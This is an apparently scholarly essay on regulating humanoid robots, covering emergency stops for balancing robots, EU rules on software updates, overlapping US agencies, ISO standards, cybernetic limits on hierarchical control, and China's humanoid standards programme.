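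Stopping a walking robot more abruptly doesn't always make it safer, because braking too sharply can knock it over. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. The engineers cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a stable standstill every time. Those twelve successes are encouraging, but they are consistent with a true failure rate of about one in five, and a few more trials could not establish a rate as low as a few failures per billion hours.

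The category of this stop is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1, but if the power stays on to keep the robot upright, it looks more like Category 2, which does not qualify as an emergency stop.

The poor fit is mostly in the technical standards rather than the legislation. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A robot that stays on its feet could meet that requirement, but one that collapses onto a worker would not. Lawmakers have also dealt with other machines that need power to be safe. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that British rules require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground after a system failure or loss of communication.

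In Brownsword's terms this is descriptive disconnection, because the purpose of the emergency stop is still sound and only the assumed method fails. Even if a committee redrafted the standard tomorrow, it would not know what failure rate a balancing controller can achieve or how to test for it. The legal account barely covers this lack of evidence, which is closer to Collingridge's problem of early ignorance than to slow drafting.

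### Sitting down as a safety function

Robot makers are developing safety systems before the standards are ready. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company's approach changed with experience. Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication failed. Later versions carried the controller on board and made a Category 1 stop when they lost contact. Even so, the company has deployed Digit only behind barriers.

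Barriers limit how many robots a site can use. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). The company's answer is Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and depending on what it detects, it steers away, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026).

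Sitting down is a clever response to the fail-passive gap. A seated robot has little distance left to fall, so the controller can cut its power, leaving it in the unpowered state that conventional safety rules require. The gap then lasts only while the robot lowers itself, when it still depends on its balancing controller. The design also newly depends on software to recognise the person. Agility has added a handheld pendant, made by FORT Robotics, that lets a supervisor stop a robot. Digit 5 ships in 2027, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*.

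No one has yet shown how safe the design is. Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Automation World reports that the safety controller on an earlier Digit provides functions at performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even with no such failures across the fleet, 65,000 hours would rule out only rates above roughly one in 20,000 hours, and those robots worked behind barriers. The evidence will therefore have to come mainly from analysis and targeted testing. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026) argues that few humanoid makers provide credible data on stability or reliability, and that specialised machines are the safer choice.

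The fail-passive gap comes from balancing, so some machines sold as humanoids don't have it. A buyer who doesn't need legs can avoid much of the problem by choosing a robot on a stable wheeled base.

### A machine that changes after sale

A conformity assessment is informative only if the product stays roughly as it was when the maker sold it. Modifying a machine used to require someone to visit with tools, but the maker of the Rotterdam robot can modify it overnight with a software update.

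The Machinery Regulation allows for software that is added or changed after a machine is built. *New rules for machinery products* (2023), a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that an assembly already counts as machinery if it lacks only the software for its intended application. Software sold separately can also count as a safety component. Later changes to a machine are covered by the Regulation's rules on "substantial modification". The company blog of item, a German engineering supplier, explains that this means a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new safety risk or increases an existing one.

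To count as a substantial modification, a change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for the machine's stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. The test might apply to the Rotterdam robot as follows.

| Change | Did the maker plan it? | Does it raise a risk? | Does it call for new protection? | Likely result |
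|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's update improves the grip on wet boxes | Yes | No | No | Not substantial |
| The maker's update lets the robot walk faster with a load | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Not substantial, because the maker planned it |
| The warehouse installs another firm's model so that the robot can lift sacks overhead | No | Yes | Yes, for stability | Substantial, and the warehouse becomes the legal manufacturer |

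The middle row shows the weakness. The maker controls the updates and can describe many of them as planned from the start, but the law still applies because the maker's original risk assessment has to cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The machine must also not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", in wording quoted by Perlo and colleagues. This limit works well for a robot with a short list of tasks, but it is much harder to apply to one sold on its ability to learn tasks nobody listed.

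Learned models also make it hard to tell whether an update raises a risk. The maker has to know how the update changes the robot's behaviour, and with a vision-language-action model it finds that out by testing. A new model might handle boxes better on average but still reach too close to a person's head in a situation the tests left out. The maker would then conclude in good faith that the change was not substantial, and under the definition no outside body would have to review it.

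The Regulation does require an outside assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that perform safety functions. The software that a robot like Digit 5 uses to recognise people might qualify, though it is debatable whether a model that changes only when the maker sends an update is self-evolving. A model that decides how to pick up a knife could injure someone, but it would probably not qualify because choosing a grip is not a safety function.

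The rules for oversight after sale are less detailed. Perlo and colleagues note that the Machinery Regulation requires that it always be possible to correct a machine to keep it safe. They ask whether this means intervening in real time, sending a new model or something else, and who is supposed to do the monitoring. They also call the EU's record-keeping duties contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation sets one year for certain safety data and the AI Act sets at least six months. That objection seems weak, since a firm that keeps the data for a year satisfies both.

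The problem fits Bennett Moses's category of uncertainty better than descriptive disconnection. The wording of European law has kept up with software reasonably well, but nobody can say in advance which updates will count. There is also some normative disconnection. Legislators accepted a single thorough check before sale as a reasonable compromise between safety and cost. That compromise looks less reasonable when the most important change may come in the fourth month of use. Clearer guidance could reduce the uncertainty fairly quickly, but legislators would have to decide how much checking they want after sale and who should pay for it.

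### One robot and many agencies

Safety law also sorts products by use. Different officials oversee factory saws and kitchen toasters, which works well as long as each product stays in the setting it was made for. But humanoid makers advertise a machine that can go wherever people go. In *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, AI governance specialist Ingold (2026) reports that Figure AI was testing its third model in homes by late 2025 and that Unitree was selling its R1 for $4,900. Ingold found that no US agency has comprehensive authority over such a robot.

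Suppose a family in Illinois buys a humanoid to help with an elderly grandfather. A six-year-old also lives in the house, and a home-care company sends an aide every morning.

If the robot drops a pan on the child, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the main federal agency for the safety of household goods, is responsible. Ingold writes that the agency's procedures assume products stay substantially unchanged after they leave the factory. The CPSC acknowledges in its own reporting that AI products can learn after purchase, which makes testing before sale insufficient. As of March 2026, it had not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots.

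If the robot injures the aide, the injury is also a workplace accident, and OSHA has authority over the care company as the employer. If the family had hired the aide directly, OSHA would normally have no role in the same injury, because it does not regulate households that employ domestic help.

The robot's cameras and microphones also raise privacy questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a rule that online services must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13. A robot that is always on cannot reliably tell at every moment whether the face in front of it is a child's. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. That law covers the aide and visiting neighbours as well as the family. Other states have different privacy laws,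 and Ingold counts at least 15 frameworks that a company selling nationwide would have to follow.

These duties can conflict. An update might teach the robot to recognise each member of the household so that it can keep further away from the child. An official at the CPSC would probably welcome the update as a safety improvement, but under Illinois law it might be unlawful until everyone whose face the robot scans has signed a consent form.

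Divided authority can still work. Several agencies regulate a mobile phone, for its battery, its radio signals and its handling of personal data, and the arrangement works tolerably well. Ingold's stronger point is that it is unclear which agency should receive and act on reports about robots, including near misses and unexpected autonomous behaviour. Manufacturers must already tell the CPSC about defects that could create a substantial danger to consumers. But if a robot lurches towards the child only once and hurts nobody, the incident may not be reported to any of these agencies, even though such incidents would be the earliest warning that an update had gone wrong.

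### What the new standards leave out

Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, no existing standard fully covers a balancing robot in a factory, as BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British listing of the original proposal, explains. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. A separate draft for industrial mobile robots leaves balancing machines to ISO 25785-1.

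ISO 25785-1 will close that gap, but only for industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. The standard leaves out homes and public places. It also doesn't cover hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites or loads such as molten metal, although dangerous work is among the more persuasive uses for a robot with a human shape. Robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator are excluded too.

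| Robot and setting | ISO 25785-1 (draft) | ISO 13482 (revised draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous humanoid in a factory closed to the public | In scope | Out of scope |
| Humanoid in the same factory, steered entirely by an operator | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Humanoid greeting customers in a shop | Out of scope | In scope |
| Humanoid helping in a home | Out of scope | In scope, unless it is a toy or a medical device |
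| Humanoid used by the police or armed forces | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Homes and shops therefore do have a relevant standard. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 covers both personal and professional services, and it applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them falls within its scope (ISO, 2024). It has sections on power failure, autonomous decisions, and the risk that a robot becomes unstable and falls over while travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something.

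People disagree about whether the revision goes far enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports the view of Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the revision sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft contains performance requirements for safety functions and a section on verification for most hazards, so the criticism is fairest if it concerns how people and robots behave around each other over time. The draft warns that some of the figures it borrows may not suit elderly people and children. One source of the borrowed figures is the standard on placing safeguards, which assumes that people walk at a certain speed.

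In Bennett Moses's terms, rules that cover too little are the main problem here, but the narrow scope of ISO 25785-1 is at least partly sensible. In a factory, the employer can train the workers, keep the floor clear and decide who comes in. Agility Robotics, which is helping to write the standard, argues that places open to the public will need far more advanced technology and much stronger evidence of safety. Extending the standard to homes now would not supply that evidence. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, which presents the IEEE study group's findings, Prather recommends classifying humanoids by their physical capabilities, behaviour, setting and exposure to risk rather than by appearance. That would help with robots that move between settings, though somebody would still have to collect the data for each setting.

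The exclusion of operator-steered robots is harder to defend on safety grounds. A humanoid under remote control falls just as hard when its power fails, and the operator may be in another building with a poor view of the floor. The drafters presumably had in mind something like a forklift, with a driver who watches where it is going. The word "solely" also makes the boundary easy to cross. A maker could sell a factory robot for remote operation, outside the standard, and later update its software so that it can walk by itself. The robot would then be the kind of machine the standard is for, but EU law would probably not treat the update as a substantial modification if the maker had planned it from the start.

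## Why might a chain of command be unable to steer such a system?

Committees can rewrite a rule that fits badly. But the new rule would soon fit badly too if the people at the top of a regulatory hierarchy could never take in enough information about humanoid robots, or never act on it in time. People who call the mismatch structural mean something like this. Their arguments come mostly from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, and from later work on complex systems. Some of the results are theorems, but they apply to the regulation of robots only if it satisfies their assumptions, which is much less clear.

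### Enough responses for every hazard

The oldest of the theorems comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), in which the British psychiatrist Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. An opponent picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, which stands for a response. The entry where they cross is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is acceptable.

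Suppose that a robot can meet 60 distinct hazards and that its regulator has 12 responses. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different hazards never produces the same outcome. The 12 responses can therefore bring at most 12 hazards to any one outcome, so the 60 hazards lead to at least 60/12 = 5 distinct outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least 48 of the 60 hazards lead to unacceptable outcomes.

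In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* distinct outcomes. This result is the basis of requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are distinct disturbances to counter. Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns the ways one can fill in a table of outcomes for each disturbance and response. No invention could therefore refute it, but we can learn nothing about robots from it until somebody has shown which outcome each disturbance and response would produce in their case.

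Safety engineers spend much of their time getting around Ashby's assumption. A fence is the simplest example, because the outcome for people outside it is the same whether the robot stumbles, swings an arm too wide or drops its load. Ashby compared such passive protection to a tortoise's shell, and gave a relaxed version of the law that allows for repeated outcomes. If each response can bring up to five hazards to the same outcome, 12 responses may be enough for all 60. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, includes passive protection in the formula as a separate term, which reduces the number of responses the regulator needs.

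The emergency stop also deals with many hazards at once, but it is less dependable for walking robots because they can fall when power is cut (the fail-passive gap). Officials can still order a whole model off the market, whatever is wrong with it. That response is crude, but it does not require them to understand the fault first.

Counting the hazards is also harder than the example suggests. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) points out that only situations requiring different responses count, and that a system's complexity depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. A finger crushed in a drawer and a finger crushed in a door may be two hazards to someone designing a robot's hand but one to someone drafting a statute. Whether humanoids present 60 hazards or six million therefore depends on the level of detail chosen. The paper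 adds that having enough responses is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

Ashby listed several options for a regulator that seems to have too few responses. It can lower its standards, which Ashby thought a rather trivial solution, or increase its own capacity. It may also discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. Ashby's example is a heated water bath that a draught, sunshine or a cold object can disturb. A year with 400 such disturbances can unfold in 3^400 different ways, but three correct responses are enough for all of them because the disturbances come one at a time. General laws rely on the same kind of repetition, so a rule that robots must slow down near people does not need a separate clause for each encounter.

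A regulator can also build a machine to do the regulating, and safety law does something close to this with robots. The maker assesses the risks, the robot's own controller reacts within a fraction of a second, and the state only has to supervise the people who build the controller. The robot itself can then supply most of the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. Supervision is the weak point because nobody yet has a failure rate for a balancing controller such as the Unitree G1's, though more testing could reduce this lack of data.

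Ashby's law therefore only partly supports the structural premise. Under the law, a regulator with too few distinct responses must fail, but governments may have enough because they can use catch-all responses and delegate the rest.

### What has to pass through the top

A regulator gains little from having many possible responses if it doesn't know which one to choose. By Ashby's law, its control is limited by how much information it can receive and pass on. In an exercise in Ashby's book, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). The general receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the ten million needed for complete control. Even with perfect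 intelligence, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

A ministry that receives incident reports from thousands of warehouses may look equally overwhelmed. But the calculation assumes that the divisions manoeuvre independently, and the general needs far less information if they always move together. Similarly, a thousand incidents caused by one software fault present the ministry with one problem. Ashby warned against blaming a system's size for difficulties that come from its variety, and a hundred thousand identical robots may be easier to regulate than fifty experimental ones.

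Ashby also applied the law to politics and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power", though he left this claim to be tested in the future. In *Complexity Rising*, Bar-Yam develops the same idea into an argument about hierarchies in general.

Bar-Yam starts with an idealised hierarchy in which all coordination goes through superiors. If two workers want to do something together, the request goes up to a boss they share, and instructions come back down. Anything the largest divisions do together must therefore pass through the person at the top, so the coordinated behaviour of the whole organisation can be no more complex than what this one person can handle. Extra layers of managers help for a while, because each manager supervises fewer people and passes on a simplified account, but they do not remove the limit at the top.

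Bar-Yam's most familiar example is a city's food supply. A large city may have thousands of shops and tens of thousands of restaurants, all with different needs, and suppliers deliver to them every day without anyone directing the whole system. A central planner could hope to manage this only by limiting it to a few products in a few shops. Bar-Yam connects this with the food shortages in communist countries. The history is consistent with the argument, but planned economies also had controlled prices and poor incentives, so it is hard to tell how much overloaded planners contributed to the shortages.

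The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and much of it disappears when an office turns it into statistics. Prices let people coordinate without collecting it in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it, even if they never learn why it is scarce.

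Bar-Yam's limit is on how much information the person at the top can process. A ministry might ease that limit with better computers and still lack the knowledge that, in Hayek's account, never reaches the top. For example, warehouse staff may know that people cut across the robots' aisle at the end of every shift, but no accident form records this until somebody gets hurt.

Hayek's argument is less damaging to safety regulation than to economic planning, for two reasons. First, Hayek accepted that a body of experts may be best placed to gather scientific knowledge, and a robot standard needs much knowledge of this kind, such as how fast people walk or how much force a hand can bear. Second, Hayek's alternative depends on prices. A near miss has no market price that would prompt a robot maker in another country to change its software, so leaving decisions to people on the spot would not by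 itself spread what they know.

If all coordination passes through one person, Bar-Yam's limit follows in much the same way as Ashby's. But Bar-Yam acknowledges that real organisations are not strict hierarchies. They contain links between people who have no authority over each other, and these links allow the organisation as a whole to behave in more complex ways than anyone in charge of it. Robot regulation has many such links. For example, the engineers drafting ISO 25785-1 settle technical questions among themselves without sending each one to the European Commission.

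The limit also applies only to coordinated behaviour. Bar-Yam says that variety among individuals does not by itself break a hierarchy. Forty thousand humanoids doing different jobs in separate buildings may need little coordination from above, and a speed limit can apply to all of them. Authorities need more coordination when one's decision changes another's problem. For example, an update that let the household robot in Illinois recognise a child could improve product safety but breach privacy law. Even then, officials would have to coordinate only two or three agencies, which is well within what a person can handle.

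Nobody has measured how complex humanoid regulation is or how much complexity the people at the top of it can handle. The claim that the complexity already exceeds their capacity therefore rests on an analogy with armies, factories and planned economies. It might be right, but neither Ashby nor Bar-Yam has proved it.

*Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) gives a reason to keep some central authority. It adds to Ashby's law the requirement that a system's parts act together on a large enough scale. A thousand local inspectors could respond to robots in far more varied ways than one ministry, but if each acted alone, they would struggle to withdraw a faulty update from every robot on the same day.

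### The case for layers

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how organisations make decisions, gave a well-known defence of layered systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts and whose work is often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Tempus assembles each watch in one run, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

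Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Hora completes about nine in ten assemblies at the first attempt and loses about five parts' work when interrupted. Tempus completes only 44 watches in every million attempts and loses about 100 parts' work with each failure. Simon multiplies these ratios and estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. His estimate leaves out the work in Hora's successful assemblies, and including it lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

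Simon argued that complex systems can develop much faster if they pass through stable intermediate forms. Another of his examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Similarly, when an accident report shows which provision failed, regulators can revise that provision and leave the rest alone.

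Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Suppose a building has thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If some cubicles start hot and others cold, each room settles at its own temperature within hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures. Because a change to one part of such a system seldom forces an immediate change elsewhere, the system can adapt quickly.

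Simon defends a particular kind of hierarchy. He used the word for any system of parts within parts, whether or not anyone gives orders, and reserved "formal hierarchy" for the kind with bosses and subordinates. He added that even formal hierarchy exists only on paper, since people in real organisations deal with each other in many other ways. Simon and Bar-Yam could both be right about the same government, because Bar-Yam objects to passing all coordination through one person, while Simon defends parts that mostly don't need coordination.

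The regulation of humanoids is partly layered in Simon's sense. Because the EU leaves technical details to standards, a committee can change a test method without lawmakers amending the statute. Work on different standards can also proceed separately, as it has for training data and for balancing robots.

Other connections are tighter. The copyright dispute put the EU's recognition of the revised ISO 10218 in doubt, an example of what Simon would call a disturbance in one room spreading to another. Standards also rely on each other, so the stop categories written for ordinary machines constrain the design of walking robots.

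The robot itself may be the larger problem, because one new vision-language-action model can affect product safety, working conditions and privacy at once. Researchers could test this by counting how many separate bodies had to change a rule or an approval for each major update, though nobody seems to have published such a count. If usually only one body had to, the layers would be working as Simon describes.

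Simon wrote that his theory might have "relevance" to other kinds of system, but that "application" would be too strong a term. His calculation is sound for watches, but when applied to regulation it is an analogy, like Bar-Yam's. It does suggest a more practical remedy, which is to redraw the boundaries between rules so that a typical software update falls under a single rule.

### Correcting a growing problem from old reports

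A regulator with enough responses and information may still fail if the information is old. Ashby distinguished between reacting to a threat and reacting to its result. A mouse that runs when it sees the cat reacts to the threat. When someone puts a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat responds only after the water cools, so it reacts to the result.

Ashby showed that a regulator like a thermostat can never be perfect, because it gets information about disturbances only from its own errors, and the better it works, the less information it gets. It can still be very useful if small errors give warning of large ones. For household robots, the small errors are near misses, so it matters that no American agency is clearly responsible for collecting reports of them.

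A simple model shows what delay does to this kind of regulation. Let *x*(*t*) be the size of a problem at time *t*, for instance the number of robots with some unsafe behaviour above the level that society tolerates. Left alone, the problem grows at rate *g*. The regulator corrects it in proportion to its size, but sees the size as it was *τ* years ago. The rate of change is then

*x*′(*t*) = *g*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t* − *τ*),

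where *k* is the strength of the correction. A negative *x* means that the regulator has gone too far and suppressed more than it intended.

The mathematician N. D. Hayes worked out in 1950 exactly when the solutions of equations like this die away. The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must exceed *g*. But *k* must also stay below a limit, because a strong correction based on old figures overshoots. That limit falls as the delay *τ* grows, and once *gτ* reaches 1, no value of *k* works.

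The limit can be derived with school trigonometry. When *k* is exactly at the ceiling, the problem swings up and down forever at a constant size, like *x*(*t*) = cos(*ωt*). Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

*k*·cos(*ωτ*) = *g* and *k*·sin(*ωτ*) = *ω*.

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(*ωτ*) = *ω*/*g*. With *y* = *ωτ*, this becomes tan(*y*)/*y* = 1/(*gτ*). For any angle between zero and a right angle, tan(*y*) is larger than *y*, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if *gτ* is less than 1. As *gτ* approaches 1, *y* shrinks towards zero and the maximum *k* falls to *g*, which is also the minimum, so the range of workable corrections shrinks to nothing.

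For a problem that doubles every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The longest tolerable delay is 1/*g*, or about 1.44 years (17 months). The table shows how the range of workable corrections narrows as the delay approaches that limit.

| Age of the information | *k* must be above | *k* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 15 months | 0.69 | 0.85 |
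| 18 months | No value works | No value works |

The limit is always 1.44 times the doubling time, or about nine months for a problem that doubles every six months and almost three years for one that doubles every two years.

If the number of unsafe robots doubles every year, a regulator whose figures are 18 months old sees only about 35 for every 100 that exist. To stop the growth, it has to correct nearly three times as hard as it would with current figures. Once the growth stops, the reported number keeps rising for another 18 months because the reports reflect earlier growth, so the regulator keeps tightening its correction while the problem is already shrinking. Eventually the reports show a small problem, the regulator relaxes, and the next upswing is larger than the last.

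Anticipation avoids the limit because the correction no longer depends on the old figure alone. Suppose the regulator knows the growth rate and has recorded every correction it made during the past *τ* years. It can calculate the problem's current size by taking the old figure, adding the growth since then and subtracting the effect of those corrections. If it corrects in proportion to that result, the equation becomes *x*′(*t*) = (*g* − *k*)·*x*(*t*), and any *k* above *g* shrinks the problem, however long the delay.

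A regulator that only scales up the old figure for expected growth is in effect choosing a larger *k*, and by Hayes's theorem, no *k* works once the delay is too long. The regulator also has to allow for measures whose effects have not yet appeared in the reports, and its forecast has to be reasonably good. If it assumes yearly doubling, it will badly underestimate a problem that doubles every six months.

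Some kinds of anticipation don't require this sort of forecast. If a law requires a test before sale, regulators can respond to the threat, as Ashby's mouse does, instead of waiting for a count of unsafe robots. A government could also limit how many robots of a new model enter service until the model has a safety record, which would reduce *g* and make a longer delay tolerable.

Hayes's result is a theorem, but applying it to humanoids is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *k* or *τ* for any robot regulator, and the number of unsafe robots may not grow at the same rate as the number of robots. Real regulation also doesn't adjust smoothly. A published standard keeps applying to new machines without further work, and an order to withdraw a model can take effect long before any committee meets. Control may therefore still be possible even though the three years planned for ISO 25785-1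 exceeds the 17-month limit.

The equation also has no term for hierarchy, so a network of equals that acted on 18-month-old figures would do just as badly. The model supports the structural premise only if hierarchies cannot avoid long delays, which needs separate evidence.

### Firms that respond to the rules

Robot makers read the rules and plan around them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, treats this as the central difficulty for AI regulation in general. Paz, an engineer at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, describes AI and the organisations around it as a complex adaptive system, one whose members keep changing their behaviour in response to each other and to the rules. A new rule changes what firms want to do, and the harm may move somewhere the rule does not cover.

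Paz illustrates this with a regulator that wants to prevent discrimination in automated decisions, such as those on hiring and credit. It classes AI systems that make these decisions as high-risk and requires audits and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting one system into several parts, such as a filter, a recommendation tool and a human reviewer, each below the legal threshold. Every part passes its audit and compliance figures look excellent, but the parts together still discriminate, and smaller firms that cannot afford the paperwork leave the market.

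The same could happen with humanoids. A maker might sell a body with only basic movements and leave the AI model to a second company and the skills to a third, so that no product looked dangerous by itself. The draft rules already contain some loopholes. For example, they exclude robots that an operator steers and are more lenient about updates that the maker planned from the start.

Paz offers the discrimination case as an illustration, without data, and says that the pattern occurs repeatedly but names no instances. There is evidence from elsewhere that firms design products around tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. This shows that a maker can use software to satisfy an inspector without satisfying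 the purpose of the rule. But it is one case of deliberate fraud, and regulators eventually caught it. Nothing similar seems to have come to light with humanoids.

Adapting to a rule can also make a product safer. Agility Robotics adapted Digit 5 to the existing stop rules by making it sit down near people, and if the design works, fewer people will get hurt. Paz allows for firms adapting but concentrates on cases where harm moves elsewhere. The paper leaves open the empirical question of how often that happens compared with how often harm decreases.

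Paz concludes that more refined risk categories cannot solve the problem, because the fault lies in treating risk as a fixed property of a product. This conclusion seems too strong. In the example, the firms' manoeuvre would fail if the regulator set its threshold for the whole decision instead of for each component. The firms might then find another manoeuvre, and the regulator would have to respond again. That is a reason to expect continuing work and some failures, but it does not show that regulation must ultimately fail.

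Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue in *A World of Views* that bureaucratic organisations assume "predictability and slow change in the world", and that both assumptions are becoming false for three reasons. Close connections allow a local disturbance to spread quickly. People react to predictions about themselves, as when traders sell a share because they expect others to sell it. Events also speed up until an organisation can't process information fast enough, leaving it effectively blind. In a strict hierarchy, a shock to the top can also paralyse everything below.

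Their essay is openly speculative and mostly concerns a distant future with several kinds of intelligence. Its evidence that less hierarchical arrangements can work comes largely from open-source software, such as the Apache web server, which eight programmers started in 1995. Apache succeeded, but its developers could publish a bad version and correct it later with little harm done, whereas a bad safety rule for robots may injure people before anyone corrects it. Veitas and Weinbaum also describe the living world, which they admire for its ability to thrive on shocks, as a nested hierarchy of systems. That is hierarchy in Simon's sense, so they mainly object to command from the top.

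Some rules, including the procedures of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, are based on the assumption that change is slow. But the EU's legislature and Commission form at least as long a chain of command, and their Machinery Regulation makes some provision for software updates. The assumption seems limited to certain rules, mostly older ones, and legislators can write rules without it.

Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, suggest why some lag might remain under any arrangement. Institutions become confident in a rule only after observing much of what it covers, and new behaviour keeps appearing in the meantime. If this is right, they write, a "governance deficit" is unavoidable. They present the idea conditionally and support it mainly with parallels between societies and nervous systems, so it is still a hypothesis.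 It would also apply to any group that makes rules from experience, with or without a chain of command.

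## Is the delay built into hierarchies, or chosen?

A regulator can fail because its information is out of date, but this counts against hierarchies only if they cannot avoid long delays. No theorem settles whether they can, so we have to look at cases. If the third premise is right, states run by command from the top should be slow to produce rules even when their leaders are in a hurry.

### China's programme

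China is a good test because it is one of the most centralised large states, makes most of the world's humanoids and has the most active programme of rule-making for them. Its ministries have published so many documents that it is hard to keep track of which ones are binding.

The series began on 28 February 2026, when a technical committee presented a "standard system" for humanoids and embodied AI in Beijing. More than 120 researchers, executives and policymakers attended, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The document is closer to an outline than to the finished standards that the headline of CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) suggests. It divides the field into six parts, one of them safety and ethics, and leaves committees to write the standards for each. *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied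 Intelligence*, from SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists several related standards as still open for comment.

The industry ministry's August draft, which eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026) describes as building on the February system, is also a plan for writing standards. It sets a target of at least 100 standards by 2028 and calls for more than 200 companies to apply them and for each robot to have a unique identifier, Xinhua reports. The public had 30 days to comment. A report on the ethics of embodied AI followed in October, sorting risks into five levels by how serious their consequences could be. *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (2026) quotes an official at the state electronics standards institute who promises faster work on national standards, but the ethics report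 creates no duties.

On 30 November the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots. Under the guidelines, developers should clearly mark robots as robots and give people a way to suspend or end what a robot is doing. Robots meant for children, elderly people or people with disabilities should not manipulate their users' emotions or make them over-reliant (People's Daily Online, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). The guidelines are final, but they are guidance rather than binding rules.

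Two days later the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards, which would bind every maker. The ethical design standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, to get the user's confirmation before intimate contact, and to have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. The other eight cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. The announcement reported by 周 and 张 shows that the ministry was seeking comment from 3 to 9 December on its plan to write the nine standards, an earlier step than the draft that Stan and others describe. Under China's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards, officials approve a project before it goes through drafting, public comment, technical review and notification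 of foreign governments.

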